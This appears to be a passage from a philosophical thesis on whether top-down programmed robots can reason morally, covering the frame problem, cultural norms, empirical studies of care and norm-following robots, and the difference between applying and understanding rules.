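| Laughter | Birthday | An old friend is telling a funny story about the dead man |
| Tears | Funeral | A small guest has just lost a game |

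None of these features settles the matter alone, so the programmer has to consider combinations. With 20 features that are each either present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A computer could easily store a verdict for each, but no one could write them all. In practice, a programmer would give each feature a weight and add up the weights of those present, which takes only 20 numbers. This computation is trivial, so the difficulty here is anticipating what the signs will mean, rather than the "impossible computational load" that Grüneberg mentions, following Keith Abney.

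Weights do not remove this difficulty, because they depend on the features meaning roughly what the programmer expected. Laughter is evidence of a birthday, but laughter after a story about someone everyone refers to in the past tense is evidence of a funeral, or at least not evidence against one. The programmer can add a feature for the past tense, but people also use the past tense at an eightieth birthday when they talk about the old man's schooldays. Each correction relies on another feature that can also mislead, which is a small instance of Dreyfus's regress.

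Sometimes the decisive fact cannot be observed in the room. The host's child may understand what is going on because she knows that her grandfather died on Tuesday and that her mother cried at breakfast. She could not have learned this from the snacks. A robot that had been in the kitchen that morning could have recorded both events, but it would also have recorded that the milk was running low and that a parcel had arrived. To use the right record in the afternoon, it would have to recognize that the death is relevant to a plate of sandwiches.

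To handle situations of this kind, the early AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank suggested giving programs stereotypes of familiar situations, which they called frames and scripts. A robot with a birthday script would assume there were a cake and presents unless it saw otherwise, and would pay attention to departures from the pattern. Dennett grants that such programs often behave quite naturally, but he objects that the designer has solved the relevance problem in advance for the situations the agent is likely to meet. When the world departs from the script in a way the designer did not foresee, the program typically cannot recover, and someone has to patch it. If a family held a birthday party for a woman who had died a month earlier, the robot's scripts for birthdays and for mourning would both fit, but neither would be a good guide.

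The engineer has easier options. The family could tell the robot that there is a funeral today. That would work, but a person would then have prepared the case for it, as in most of the systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed. The designer could also train a recogniser on thousands of pictures of social occasions, but then the robot would no longer be purely top-down.

A more interesting option is to have the robot speak quietly and offer no congratulations whenever it is unsure. Being subdued at a birthday party does little damage, so the robot could behave tolerably at both events without telling them apart. This is a real objection to the example, since Grüneberg says only that the child can understand the situation "or at least" guess it, and a cautious child would do much the same. But the solution depends on the designer noticing that being cheerful at the wrong event is worse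 than being gloomy at the wrong event. The robot would need a different default for the next pair of occasions, and at a wedding, guests might take its failure to congratulate the couple as disapproval.

Identifying the occasion is also not enough. A robot that knows it is at a funeral has a reason not to sing, but that knowledge does not settle whether it should offer the widow a chair, interrupt a eulogy because a guest looks faint, or keep the dog away from the food.

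### Deciding when a duty applies

Grüneberg argues that the major moral theories all run into the frame problem when someone tries to program them. In *Moral machines and the threat of ethical nihilism*, Beavers (2011) similarly finds that Kantian and utilitarian designs both face a "moral frame problem", though at different points.

Duties look easier to program because a designer can write them as rules. The standard example is Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first law says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. The laws are strictly ranked, so a program should have no trouble resolving conflicts between them, but determining when the first law applies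 is difficult.

A robot may have to decide whether to help a frail patient walk. She may fall if she walks, but if she stays in bed, she will lose strength and be more likely to fall next month. A robot that treated any risk of harm as a violation could therefore neither help her up nor leave her in bed. It needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and Grüneberg thinks that no one can define rules for this beforehand, even for legal purposes, let alone moral ones. The acceptable risk depends on how much she wants to walk, whether the floor is wet, whether a nurse is nearby, and perhaps whether her daughter is visiting that day.

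The clause about inaction makes the problem worse, because someone somewhere is always coming to harm, and a robot that could prevent some of it by leaving the ward would have to consider leaving. Human carers rarely think about this. A designer can sensibly restrict the law to people in the building, but that restriction comes from the designer's judgement about whose harm is relevant to the robot's job, not from the law itself.

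Grüneberg's starkest example is military robots. A rule against attacking non-combatants is easy to state, but he argues, drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, that there are no well-defined criteria for telling combatants from non-combatants. Uniforms and weapons are unreliable criteria, because a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his animals, and a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is not a legitimate target despite his uniform. Whether a man with raised hands is surrendering, waving or about to throw something depends on what happened in the previous few seconds and on what he is trying to do. Briggs notes that work on ethical reasoning for machines tends to assume that the robot already has information such as whether a soldier is surrendering.

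Grüneberg adds the example of a self-driving car that must hit either a truck or a pedestrian. This example is weaker because its difficulty is not mainly about relevance. The frame problem concerns finding the facts that bear on a decision, but even with complete information about the speed of both and the injuries each collision would cause, the car's designers could still disagree about what it should do.

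### Adding up consequences

A utilitarian robot doesn't need a list of duties, but it has to predict the consequences of each available action and choose the action with the best balance of good over bad. Those consequences have no natural end, and the number of possible futures grows very quickly as the robot looks further ahead.

The number of possible futures grows quickly as a robot looks further ahead. Suppose the robot can choose among 10 actions each minute, and each action can turn out in 3 ways. The first minute can then go 10 × 3 = 30 ways, the first two minutes can go 30² = 900 ways, and *d* minutes can go 30ᵈ ways. The last column assumes a computer that evaluates a billion possible futures per second.

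| Minutes ahead | Possible futures | Time to evaluate them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 590 trillion | about 7 days |
| 20 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | about 11 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would cut the 7 days to about 10 minutes, but in a search of this kind the robot could look only about two minutes further ahead. Grüneberg, again following Abney, calls the result a "calculational impasse".

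A practical program would not search this way, though. It can discard unpromising actions early. If it keeps only 3 actions per minute and 2 outcomes of each, there are 6¹⁰ futures in ten minutes, or about 60 million, which the same computer evaluates in 0.06 seconds. It can also detect when different routes lead to the same state and evaluate that state only once. The rescue vehicle in Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' study, for example, could be in only 400 positions, however many routes connected them. Or the program can evaluate a random sample of futures and use it to estimate the rest.

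These methods refute the claim that estimating consequences "exceeds any computational power", at least if a good estimate is enough. But the program needs a basis for choosing which 3 of the 10 actions to keep and how far ahead to look. A cut-off that seems to affect only efficiency can also determine whose interests the program considers, as it did when the rescue agent stopped calculating at the pick-up.

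Grüneberg also argues that any real scenario is likely to contain variables that the programmer did not foresee. If the world model has no term for a patient's fear of being a burden, the robot will not consider that fear, whether it searches 60 million futures or 590 trillion. Faster computers and better pruning help only with futures that the model can represent.

A utilitarian might reply that people cannot calculate all the consequences of their actions either. Many utilitarians treat the greatest-happiness principle as a standard for judging whether an action was right, and recommend using rules of thumb for most everyday decisions. A robot could do the same. This is a good reply to the impasse, but the robot would still have to know when each rule applies, which is the same difficulty it has with duties.

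### Whether principles can capture morality

So far, the problem has been that a robot with adequate principles fails to apply them to the right facts. Some philosophers doubt that the principles could ever be complete. They reject codifiability, the claim that general principles can capture what morality requires in a form that could be applied without further judgement.

John McDowell gave an influential argument against codifiability in 1979. He thinks of virtue as a form of sensitivity, the ability to see what a situation calls for. A kind person does not consult a definition of kindness. If she tried to write down everything she knew about being kind, she would later meet a case where she would see that following her own rules to the letter would be a mistake. She could amend the rules, but she would be using the sensitivity they were supposed to replace.

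Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argues that a consideration can count in favour of an action in one situation and count against it, or not at all, in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender. But Dancy thinks this reason disappears if the borrower discovers that the lender stole the book from a library. A defender of principles can amend the rule to require returning things to their rightful owners. Particularists expect the amended rule to have exceptions too, such as when an owner wants his axe back so that he can attack somebody.

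The claim that no finite set of exceptionless principles can tell people what to do is separate from the claim that a consideration can favour an action in one case and count against it in another. Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz accept the first claim and reject the second. Their position is compatible with something like the Andersons' program, in which respect for a patient's autonomy always counts in favour of an action and only its weight varies. If Dancy is right and the second claim is also true, a robot with a fixed list of duties that always count the same way will sometimes go wrong, however well it sets their weights.

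Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons connect this debate with the relevance problem in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). A common view in cognitive science is that thinking consists in manipulating mental representations according to rules that a programmer could write down. This view has persistently run into the relevance problem. Horgan and Timmons draw lessons from the problem about how human thought works, and argue that these lessons favour two claims about morality: that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise it, and that people can master it even if no such system exists.

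The claim about mastery is the better supported of the two. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral distinctions must follow some pattern, since otherwise people could not learn them from a limited number of examples and apply them to new cases. But if people can generally pick out what is relevant without following programmable rules, their success in moral matters is not good evidence that morality has such rules.

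Even if people make moral judgements without using principles, there might still be principles that correctly describe every right answer. Similarly, a fielder can catch a ball without solving the equations that describe where it will land. The relevance problem is about how minds work, so it cannot establish anything about morality itself without arguments like McDowell's or Dancy's. Horgan and Timmons seem to recognise this, since they claim only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for the view that morality resists full systematisation.

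Grüneberg can remain neutral in this debate, because the robot with the drinks cans does the wrong thing even though its moral code is complete, exceptionless and one sentence long. If McDowell is right, even a robot with perfect knowledge of the facts would eventually go wrong, because its principles would not cover every situation. Either problem would make a top-down robot unreliable, so a defender of such robots has to answer both.

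### What a limited robot could do

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, replies that artificial morality does not need a complete system of principles. Horgan and Timmons accept that principles can capture part of morality, and she thinks that part may be enough of a basis for artificial morality. She concludes that the frame problem is a challenge for AI in general but does not rule out top-down moral machines.

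This is surely right about many useful machines. A principle that handles medication refusals correctly is worth having even if it doesn't apply to promises or war. Moor relies on the same idea when he suggests that robots might do well enough in a limited set of situations. Classical AI also has a good record in settings like chess, where the designers know in advance everything that could be relevant to a move.

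On a hospital ward, unlike on a chessboard, events outside the robot's task keep occurring. Suppose a patient refuses her heart tablet because it is a different colour from yesterday's and she suspects a mix-up. The robot's principle covers refusals, so it weighs her autonomy against her health and may well decide to remind her again, when it should be checking the tablet. The robot can hand difficult cases to a nurse, but only if it recognises them, and it can't tell this one from any other refusal by a misinformed patient. Partial systematisation therefore works best when something other than the robot, such as a locked door, a narrow task or an attentive nurse, keeps it to situations that its principles cover.

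Another reply is that the standard is too high, because people do not solve the relevance problem perfectly either. Dennett himself emphasises how often intelligent people overlook obvious flaws in their plans, and suggests that they avoid disaster partly by checking their progress as they go. Stephens (2014) cites many studies in which people revise their beliefs far less coherently than standard norms of rationality require.

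Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, develop this reply into an account of how people deal with the frame problem. They think Fodor has set an impossible task by supposing that a rational person uses all the relevant evidence available. In their example, someone planning dinner for a grandmother remembers that she likes Italian food and chooses osso bucco, but forgets that she once complained that good veal was impossible to find. The choice is still reasonable, because people only ever use some of the relevant evidence, and finding the rest would take more effort than it was worth.

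On their account, a piece of information is more relevant the more it affects a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. For someone with a lottery ticket, learning that she has won $500 is more relevant than learning that she has won $10, $500 or $1,000, because the first message implies everything the second does and more, and takes no extra effort to process. The mind cannot compare all possible pieces of information in this way, so it starts with whatever is easiest to notice or recall and continues as long as the results seem worth the effort.

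Fodor objected that appeals of this kind assume a boundary on the search without explaining where to draw it. Sperber and Wilson offer an explanation, but it relies on facts about living things. Starting with what comes easily to mind is a good strategy only if what comes easily to mind tends to be relevant. They argue that it does in people because evolution and learning have shaped attention and memory. For example, people notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and faces more than feet. A top-down robot has no such history. If its software checks faces before feet, a designer decided that it should. The comparison with people therefore gives a reason not to demand perfection from a robot, but it does not show that a designer's list of priorities would fail as rarely, or as harmlessly, as human attention does.

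### How strong the premise is

Grüneberg claims in step 3 of the argument that a top-down robot cannot determine what is relevant in an open situation. The evidence does not show that this is impossible. Fodor's point that anything could be relevant does not imply that a robot has to check everything, and people's use of shortcuts is evidence that a physical system can do well without doing so. Dreyfus's regress would defeat a robot that needed a rule for recognising every context, but a designer may be able to stop the regress early with a default that works well enough, such as keeping one's voice down. Briggs regards the problem as serious but sees nothing that prevents a solution in principle.

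The claim is more plausible if it describes a difficulty that engineers had not overcome by 2015, and Grüneberg's note about current technology suggests this reading. Even so, the support for it comes mostly from thought experiments about bombs, cans and funerals. Researchers had rarely put moral machines into unscripted situations and counted their mistakes. The systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed were narrow, which shows that designers had avoided the relevance problem. This is some evidence that they found it hard, but it doesn't show that they tried to solve it and failed.

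The best-supported version of step 3 is about reliability. A top-down robot will probably respond to the right features where its designers could list them. It will probably become less reliable as its surroundings depart from that list, often without detecting the change. This explains why the same software could do well on a quiet medication round and badly on the day a patient receives the wrong tablets.

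With step 3 weakened in this way, step 4 must change too. The robot will sometimes recognize what kind of occasion it has walked into and sometimes fail to. A person who misreads the mood at one gathering in ten is tactless, but nobody would conclude that she cannot reason morally. To deny that a robot with the same record reasons morally, Grüneberg would need to show that its mistakes differ in kind from hers, or that it lacks her understanding even when it gets the occasion right.

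## What cultural context is and whether it can be programmed

People use their culture to recognise what kind of event or act they are dealing with, such as whether a visit is a condolence visit or a social call, whether a remark is an insult or a joke between friends, or whether an envelope of money is a gift or a bribe. They also use it to know which norms apply, such as how long to stay with a grieving family or whether to open a gift in front of the giver. When Grüneberg claims in step 4 that top-down robots miss the cultural context, he could mean that they miss either the kind of event or the norms.

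Suppose a household robot answers the door for a woman whose husband died last week. Its designers gave it one norm for social calls (offer a drink, put on music) and another for condolence visits (speak quietly, take the visitor to the widow, leave them alone). Both norms suit this family. A neighbour arrives with a covered dish, as she does most months, and the robot puts on music. It had the right norm for a condolence visit but didn't apply it because it classified the visit as a social call.

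Now suppose the robot recognises the condolence visit but shows the neighbour out after twenty minutes, as people do where its designers live. In this community, visitors sit with the bereaved all evening. The widow can correct this mistake in one sentence, but failing to recognise a condolence visit is harder to correct. If she tells the robot that the neighbour came to offer condolences, it still won't understand what is happening next week when a former colleague of her husband's comes to return some tools and stays for an hour. Grüneberg's robot at the birthday party or funeral has this harder problem.

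### What a world model leaves out

According to Grüneberg, the world model of a top-down robot reduces the rich cultural contexts of human life to "abstract representations of single aspects". The robot therefore acts more or less independently of the culture around it. In a note citing work by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, he calls such systems "blind" because the programmer, not the robot, gives the data their meaning.

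Abstraction can't be the whole problem, because a guidebook's advice to take off shoes indoors is also an abstract description of a single aspect of a culture, and travellers who follow it behave better than those who don't. The more damaging objection is that describing aspects one at a time can leave out how they are connected. A world model might record that the visitor is a neighbour, that she is carrying food and that the husband is dead, but not that she has brought the food because he is dead.

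A designer could in principle add that fact. A program can represent a relation between a dish and a death as easily as one between a cup and a shelf. But somebody has to define the relation beforehand, and the robot has to detect it when it occurs. Grüneberg's claim is therefore best read as being about how much of a culture designers can write down and how much of that a robot can recognise. Several research groups have tried to write down cultural knowledge and get robots to recognise it.

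### Norms that depend on the context

One proposal comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and from Matthias Scheutz, whose laboratory uses DIARC. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, argue that people's norms have an organised structure and become active only in the right contexts, and they consider how to build a robot that works the same way. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, develop this idea and define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a certain context, which enough members of the community follow and demand that others follow. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other.

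In preliminary research, Malle and his co-authors asked people what one is supposed to do in various everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path. Of the norms people mentioned, 95% applied to only one scene. If culture works like this, a designer needs much more than a few general rules of politeness. Eight norms for each of 500 scenes would make 4,000 norms, and hardly any of them would be useful in a second scene.

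In the proposed format, each norm links an action to a context and has a value between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. Intermediate values distinguish conduct that people frown on from conduct they forbid. When two norms conflict, the robot can break the weaker one. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle add a way to represent uncertainty about the norms themselves in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*. The norms for a context form a network, with those that most people mention at the centre. A robot that recognised a library would activate the library norms and ignore those for jogging paths. This also saves computation, since checking every step of a plan against every known norm could quickly become unmanageable.

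To activate the right network, the robot has to recognise the context. Malle and colleagues think it implausible that a context depends on a long list of conditions that must all hold. They suggest that the robot should combine whatever signs it has into an overall estimate of how likely a context is. Here is how this might work for the neighbour with the dish, using invented numbers. The house gets 40 social calls for every condolence visit. A covered dish is 5 times as likely on a condolence visit as on a social call, dark clothes 4 times, and a lowered voice 6 times. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds of a condolence visit by 5 × 4 × 6 = 120, from 40 to 1 against to 3 to 1 in favour. Without the lowered voice, the odds would be 2 to 1 against.

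The method has an advantage over a checklist because it tolerates missing signs. But multiplying treats each sign as independent evidence. A neighbour who sang in a choir that afternoon might arrive hoarse and dressed in black, and the robot would count the voice and the clothes as two separate signs of mourning, although the concert explains both. This is a numerical version of Grüneberg's complaint about single aspects.

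Malle and colleagues also describe how individual features could activate norms directly, without the robot identifying the context. For example, a phone that belongs to someone else activates the norm against picking it up, and a person giving a speech activates the norm of keeping quiet. A robot that responded to a eulogy this way would behave well without identifying the event as a funeral. The method works only for features that require the same conduct in every context. It would work for keeping quiet during a speech, but not for deciding whether to clap at the end, because that depends on the occasion.

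Their assessment of the technology is close to Grüneberg's. They wrote in 2019 that machines had become good at classifying objects, but that recognising the relations that define a context, such as a person in a certain role performing a certain action in a certain place, was "currently out of reach". Large language models, which have come into wide use since then, have learned a good deal about social occasions from text. The researchers recommended, for the foreseeable future, a hybrid robot that starts with programmed norms and updates them through instruction and observation. They also suggested putting robots in places with a limited number of contexts, such as nursing homes. Although they are more optimistic than Grüneberg about machine norms, they did not expect designers to program a culture in advance either.

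### A robot that knows which room it is in

DIARC used to forbid an action either everywhere or nowhere. In *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) describes a version that he and his collaborators built to make prohibitions depend on context. A laser scanner measures the shape of the surroundings, and software matches the result to one of four labels: corridor, lab, washroom or study room. A planner receives the label and norms of the form "in context *C*, action *x* is forbidden", then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking any norm.

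In the demonstration, someone told the robot to report who was in the room. To do this, it first had to make a noise to get people's attention, then take a picture. The only norm forbade taking pictures in the washroom. In the other three places, the planner returned the three steps in order. In the washroom, it returned no plan and identified the conflict between taking a picture and the location. Because the planner looks ahead, the robot would not make a noise before discovering that it was not allowed to take a picture. The test was modest, since the team played back scans recorded earlier, partly to avoid gathering students during the pandemic, and the robot did not carry out the plans.

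The system has the right norm, or nearly so, but it judges what is happening by the type of room. People object to photographs in washrooms because they expect privacy there. If the cast of a student play is changing costumes in the study room, the scanner labels the room correctly, no norm applies, and the robot photographs them. If a plumber working in an empty washroom wants a photograph of a leak, the robot refuses, although nobody's privacy is at stake. Jackson notes that further sensors could supply other kinds of context. A detector for people changing clothes would solve the first problem, though it would have to work without invading their privacy itself.

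Even the washroom norm does not quite match the human one. In the planner's language, the norm requires that at every moment the robot either has not taken a picture or is not in the washroom. Unless something resets the record of the picture, a robot that had photographed the corridor could not enter the washroom later in the same plan, even though no one who understood the point of the norm would take it to forbid that.

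### Care robots with a cultural profile

Jackson's robot has to recognise its context, but people have supplied its one norm. In the CARESSES project, by contrast, researchers programmed a good deal of cultural knowledge into a care robot and told it which culture each resident belonged to. The robot stayed in one place in the resident's bedroom and talked, played music and games, showed videos or helped the resident call relatives, so it had little need to work out what kind of event it was attending.

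Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, compared two versions of the software, both running on the humanoid robot Pepper. The culturally adapted version started with a knowledge base for English, Indian or Japanese culture. With an English resident, it might wave hello and bring up football or the Second World War. It then adjusted to the person and applied what it learned to related topics, so a resident who liked sumo wrestling would hear about other aspects of Japanese culture. The generic version might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about Bollywood films. It also remembered individual answers but did not generalise from them.

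In this design, the robot uses culture to make a first guess about a person, then revises it as the person answers. This is a sensible way to limit stereotyping, but most of the guesses are about taste. An English resident who doesn't care for football isn't breaking a norm, and the robot doesn't wrong her by asking about it. The greeting is closer to what Grüneberg has in mind, since a gesture can be respectful in one culture and odd in another.

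The trial took place in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES study protocol* set a recruitment target of 45 residents. The trial was completed by 33, of whom 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese. Residents with a robot had up to 18 hours with it over two weeks, without knowing which version they had. The table shows their average scores for emotional wellbeing on a standard health questionnaire, where 100 is best.

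| Group | Residents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culturally adapted robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Generic robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| Usual care, no robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the adapted robot and usual care was statistically significant (p = 0.019), as was the difference between both robots taken together and usual care (p = 0.031). These results deserve caution. Most of the gap between the adapted robot and usual care comes from the residents without a robot, who lost about 15 points, while those with the adapted robot gained about 6. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of the residents without a robot may have been disappointed to see their neighbours receive one. They also compared the adapted robot with usual care on twelve measures, and with that many tests, one significant result could easily arise by chance.

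The comparison between the two robots bears most directly on whether designers can program culture, and the paper reports no significant difference between them. The results closest to significance had p-values of 0.065 and 0.066, though the paper's table gives the 0.065 for the comparison with usual care instead. After two weeks, residents rated the adapted robot's cultural competence at an average of 22.4 out of 28 and the generic robot's at 21.3. The generic robot, which guessed its greetings and topics, did almost as well as the one with a database about the resident's culture. With so few residents, the trial could have missed a real benefit, but it doesn't provide good evidence of one.

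The project's publicity made a stronger claim. Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) quotes the evaluation's lead author on poor mental health and loneliness: "we have demonstrated that robots can help alleviate these". However, the published trial found no significant effect on loneliness.

### What people in Japan and the United States expect of robots

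Designers who want to give a robot the local norms need to know whether people apply the same norms to robots as to each other. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) tested this in Japan and the United States in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*. Participants read about a coal mine in which a runaway train is about to kill four miners. A repairman or, in the other version, an advanced repair robot can save them by an action that will kill a fifth miner. Participants said whether the action was morally permissible. They then learned what the repairman or robot had decided, and rated on a sliding scale how much blame the repairman or robot deserved.

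In the first experiment, the action was to switch the train onto a side track. The researchers recruited Japanese participants online and compared their answers with those from an earlier American study. In the second experiment, the action was to open a chute, and the fifth miner would fall through it to his death. The researchers tested people from both countries at once, using Japanese students and American online workers. The table gives the percentage who considered the action permissible.

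| Sample | For the robot | For the human |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, side track | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| United States, side track (earlier study) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% |
| United States, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% |

In the chute story, Japanese participants were more willing to let the robot act than the human, while Americans made almost no distinction between the two. In the side-track story, the gap between robot and human was about the same size in both countries, though it was statistically significant only in Japan. The evidence for a cultural difference in the norms for robots therefore comes only from the chute story.

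Komatsu and colleagues had predicted such a difference. Earlier research had linked Japanese reluctance to sacrifice one person to save several with the stability of personal relationships in Japan. They reasoned that such stability would matter less for a robot, which has no such relationships. The experiments did not test this explanation directly. Participants' impressions of robots, such as how much they trusted them, differed between the countries but did not predict their answers about what was permissible.

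Blame was more similar across the two countries. Participants blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening the chute. When the chute stayed closed, they blamed the robot more, 23.7 on average against 14.3 for the human, and the researchers found no sign that this gap differed between the countries. The American gap was not significant by itself, perhaps because the sample was smaller. But among participants who had called opening the chute permissible and then learned that it stayed closed, the gap was just under 17 points in both countries. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can imagine why a man would hesitate to kill somebody, and forgive him for it, but find this harder with a robot.

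These findings make norms harder to program. A robot that learned about sacrifice by asking Japanese people how a person should act would learn a stricter norm than the same people apply to robots. Since only about half of the Japanese participants allowed the robot to open the chute, the designers of a robot for Japan would have no clear consensus to program.

The experiments did not test whether a robot can understand the norms that people apply to it. The robot was a character in a story which stated that it "recognizes" that the miners will die, so participants did not have to judge whether a real robot could recognise this. In the second experiment, 18.7% of participants in Japan and 25.1% in the United States refused to treat the robot as a proper target of moral judgement, for instance because it was only a machine. The researchers excluded these people from their analysis of permissibility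 and blame, so the results describe the majority who were willing to judge a robot. That willingness does not show that a robot is a proper target of moral judgement.

### Local norms and moral relativism

Step 4 of Grüneberg's argument claims only that a person often has to know the local norms to act rightly. This is much weaker than moral relativism, understood here as the view that actions are right or wrong only relative to the standards of some culture, so that no standard outside a culture could show its norms to be mistaken. Someone who believes in a universal duty to respect the bereaved can accept step 4, because the same duty may require silence in one community and loud lamentation in another.

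Grüneberg criticises standard ethics for relying on criteria for moral agency that are independent of culture, but he states in his conclusion that his own approach does not dismiss moral theory or reduce it to culture, because moral concepts still serve as criteria for legal judgements. He objects to how philosophers assess robots and leaves open whether some moral principles hold everywhere.

The distinction has practical consequences for norm networks. Malle and colleagues count an instruction as a norm if enough people follow it and demand that others do too, whether or not the instruction is good. The staff of a care home might all talk over residents with dementia as if they were not in the room, and tell off new colleagues for wasting time by listening to them. A robot that learned these norms accurately would learn to ignore the residents. Its designers could give more weight to the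 norms of the surrounding society, but those can be cruel too. A robot that is supposed to act morally therefore needs a way to criticise local norms as well as learn them. A thoroughgoing relativist would struggle to explain what such criticism could appeal to beyond the norms of some other group.

### A traveller at a foreign funeral

A woman on holiday sees a funeral procession, with people in white walking behind a brass band. She mistakes it for a wedding, so she cheers and films it. Even if somebody had told her it was a funeral, she would not have known the local norms for onlookers. She is still a moral agent, and there was nothing wrong with her reasoning. She wanted to share in a family's happiness, and cheering would have been kind at a wedding.

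A person who has completely missed the context can still reason morally, as can a tactless person who misreads one gathering in ten. To treat the robot differently, Grüneberg would have to say that people have an ability the robot lacks. The obvious candidates are the abilities to ask about the context, learn from the answer, and notice that something has gone wrong.

Robots can already ask questions and learn to some extent. Malle and colleagues propose that robots should question members of a community about their norms, as people do when visiting a foreign country. In the example of the neighbour with the dish, a designer could tell the robot to consult the widow whenever the odds were closer than 10 to 1. The Pepper robots in the care homes remembered which topics a resident disliked and tried others. These abilities are narrow, but engineers can extend them.

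Noticing a mistake is harder. The traveller doesn't ask anyone about the procession, because she is sure it is a wedding. She realises her mistake when she sees a man crying, or when the people around her turn and stare, although she never listed the signs that would count against a wedding. A robot that put the odds of a wedding at 99 to 1 would not ask either. Its designers could program it to treat frowns as a sign that it had broken a norm, but it couldn't tell from the frowns whether the problem was the cheering, the filming or where it was standing. The traveller might not know at first either, but she would probably work it out sooner, since she has spent her life among people who take offence at things. So far the difference between her and the robot is one of degree, though a very large one.

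Grüneberg's best reply is that the traveller comes from a culture of her own. She misread the white clothes and brass band, but she knows what a funeral is. Once someone tells her this is one, she stops cheering and puts her phone away, although nobody has given her a rule about either. The robot, told the same thing, activates whatever norms its designers have programmed for funerals. Olson (2025) makes a similar point in *A Formal Theory of Norms* about Google Assistant, which he says does not yet know "that, or why" it should not tell him the weather while he is asleep. A programmer could teach it that it shouldn't with a single rule about bedtime, but if it knew why, it would also avoid waking a baby in the next room.

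This may be a difference in kind, but it is no longer specifically about culture. With enough norms stored, a robot might put away its camera, keep quiet and leave the widow alone as reliably as the traveller does. Anyone who still denied that it was reasoning morally would have to argue that it didn't grasp the reason for doing these things, which is that the people in the procession are grieving. That objection would apply equally to a robot that had never left home and knew every local custom.

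## What separates moral reasoning from following moral rules

A robot that stays quiet at a funeral because its software has a rule about funerals behaves like a considerate guest. Grüneberg would still deny that it does any "meaningful moral reasoning", but he doesn't define "meaningful". The possible meanings depend on what people do, besides applying rules, when they reason about right and wrong.

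### Four ways to follow a rule

Suppose a care home has a rule that nobody may tell a visitor about a resident's health unless the resident has agreed. People and machines can follow this rule in four ways, each more demanding than the one before:

- They conform to the rule if their behaviour happens to fit it. The home's vacuum cleaner conforms perfectly, since it has never told anybody anything.
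- They apply the rule if they represent it and the representation causes their behaviour.
- They see the point of the rule if they recognise why it applies in the case at hand.
- They question the rule if they can ask whether it is a good one and revise it if it isn't.

When a visitor asks whether a resident has diabetes, a top-down robot applies its rule against disclosing health information without consent. The software classifies the question as a request for health information, finds no record of consent, and makes the robot decline to answer. An engineer could confirm that the rule causes the refusal by deleting the rule and asking again.

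Testing whether the robot also understands the purpose of the rule requires cases where following the wording doesn't serve that purpose. At teatime, with three visitors at the table, the robot tells the resident that it is time for her insulin. The software detects no violation because the robot is speaking to her and no visitor has asked anything, but the visitors learn that she is diabetic. The next day she collapses, and a paramedic asks what medication she takes. The robot refuses to answer because its software classifies the paramedic as a visitor. A nurse who understood that the rule gives residents control over who knows about their health would have whispered the reminder at teatime and answered the paramedic.

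The designers could also program the purpose of the rule, for example by giving the robot the goal of letting residents control who learns about their health and having it predict who will overhear each announcement. It would then whisper about the insulin. The Andersons' program already does something similar, since it bases its verdicts about refusals on more general duties. A top-down robot can therefore have a reason for a rule, in the sense that a broader principle in its software supports it. But it has no reason for the broader principle, and it still won't answer the paramedic until the designers add that saving the resident's life matters more.

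People run out of reasons too. Most people, if asked why strangers shouldn't know about someone's illnesses, would mention embarrassment or prejudice and then have little to add. But they can usually recognise a new kind of embarrassment even if no one has described it to them.

Questioning a rule is harder for a robot than following it. Suppose a care robot may tell visitors about a resident only if the resident agrees. A resident with advanced dementia can no longer agree to anything, so the robot can't tell her husband how she slept. A nurse would soon point out that the rule needs an exception, but the robot refuses him every morning. Its designers could program it to reconsider when it upsets people. Allen recommends something similar in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, where a robot that causes anger or sadness should re-evaluate what it did, though it shouldn't always change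 its behaviour. But a neighbour who only wanted gossip would also be angry, so the robot needs a standard for telling his anger from the husband's distress. If the designers supply that standard, the robot can revise its rule about visitors only by applying another rule that it cannot question.

### Symbols without understanding

Some philosophers would say that the robot doesn't understand even the rule it applies. The best-known argument for this is the Chinese room, which John Searle published in 1980. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside push questions written in Chinese through a slot. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and pushes them back. The book is so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man doesn't understand a word. Searle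 argues that a computer, like the man, only manipulates symbols by their form, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

The argument also applies to moral symbols. Suppose the man's slips control the robot in the care home. When a visitor asks about a resident's diabetes, the man receives a slip describing the question, and the slip he returns makes the robot decline to answer. He has protected the resident's privacy without knowing that she exists. If a printing error had swapped two lines in the book, he would have made the robot announce her diagnosis and not noticed anything wrong.

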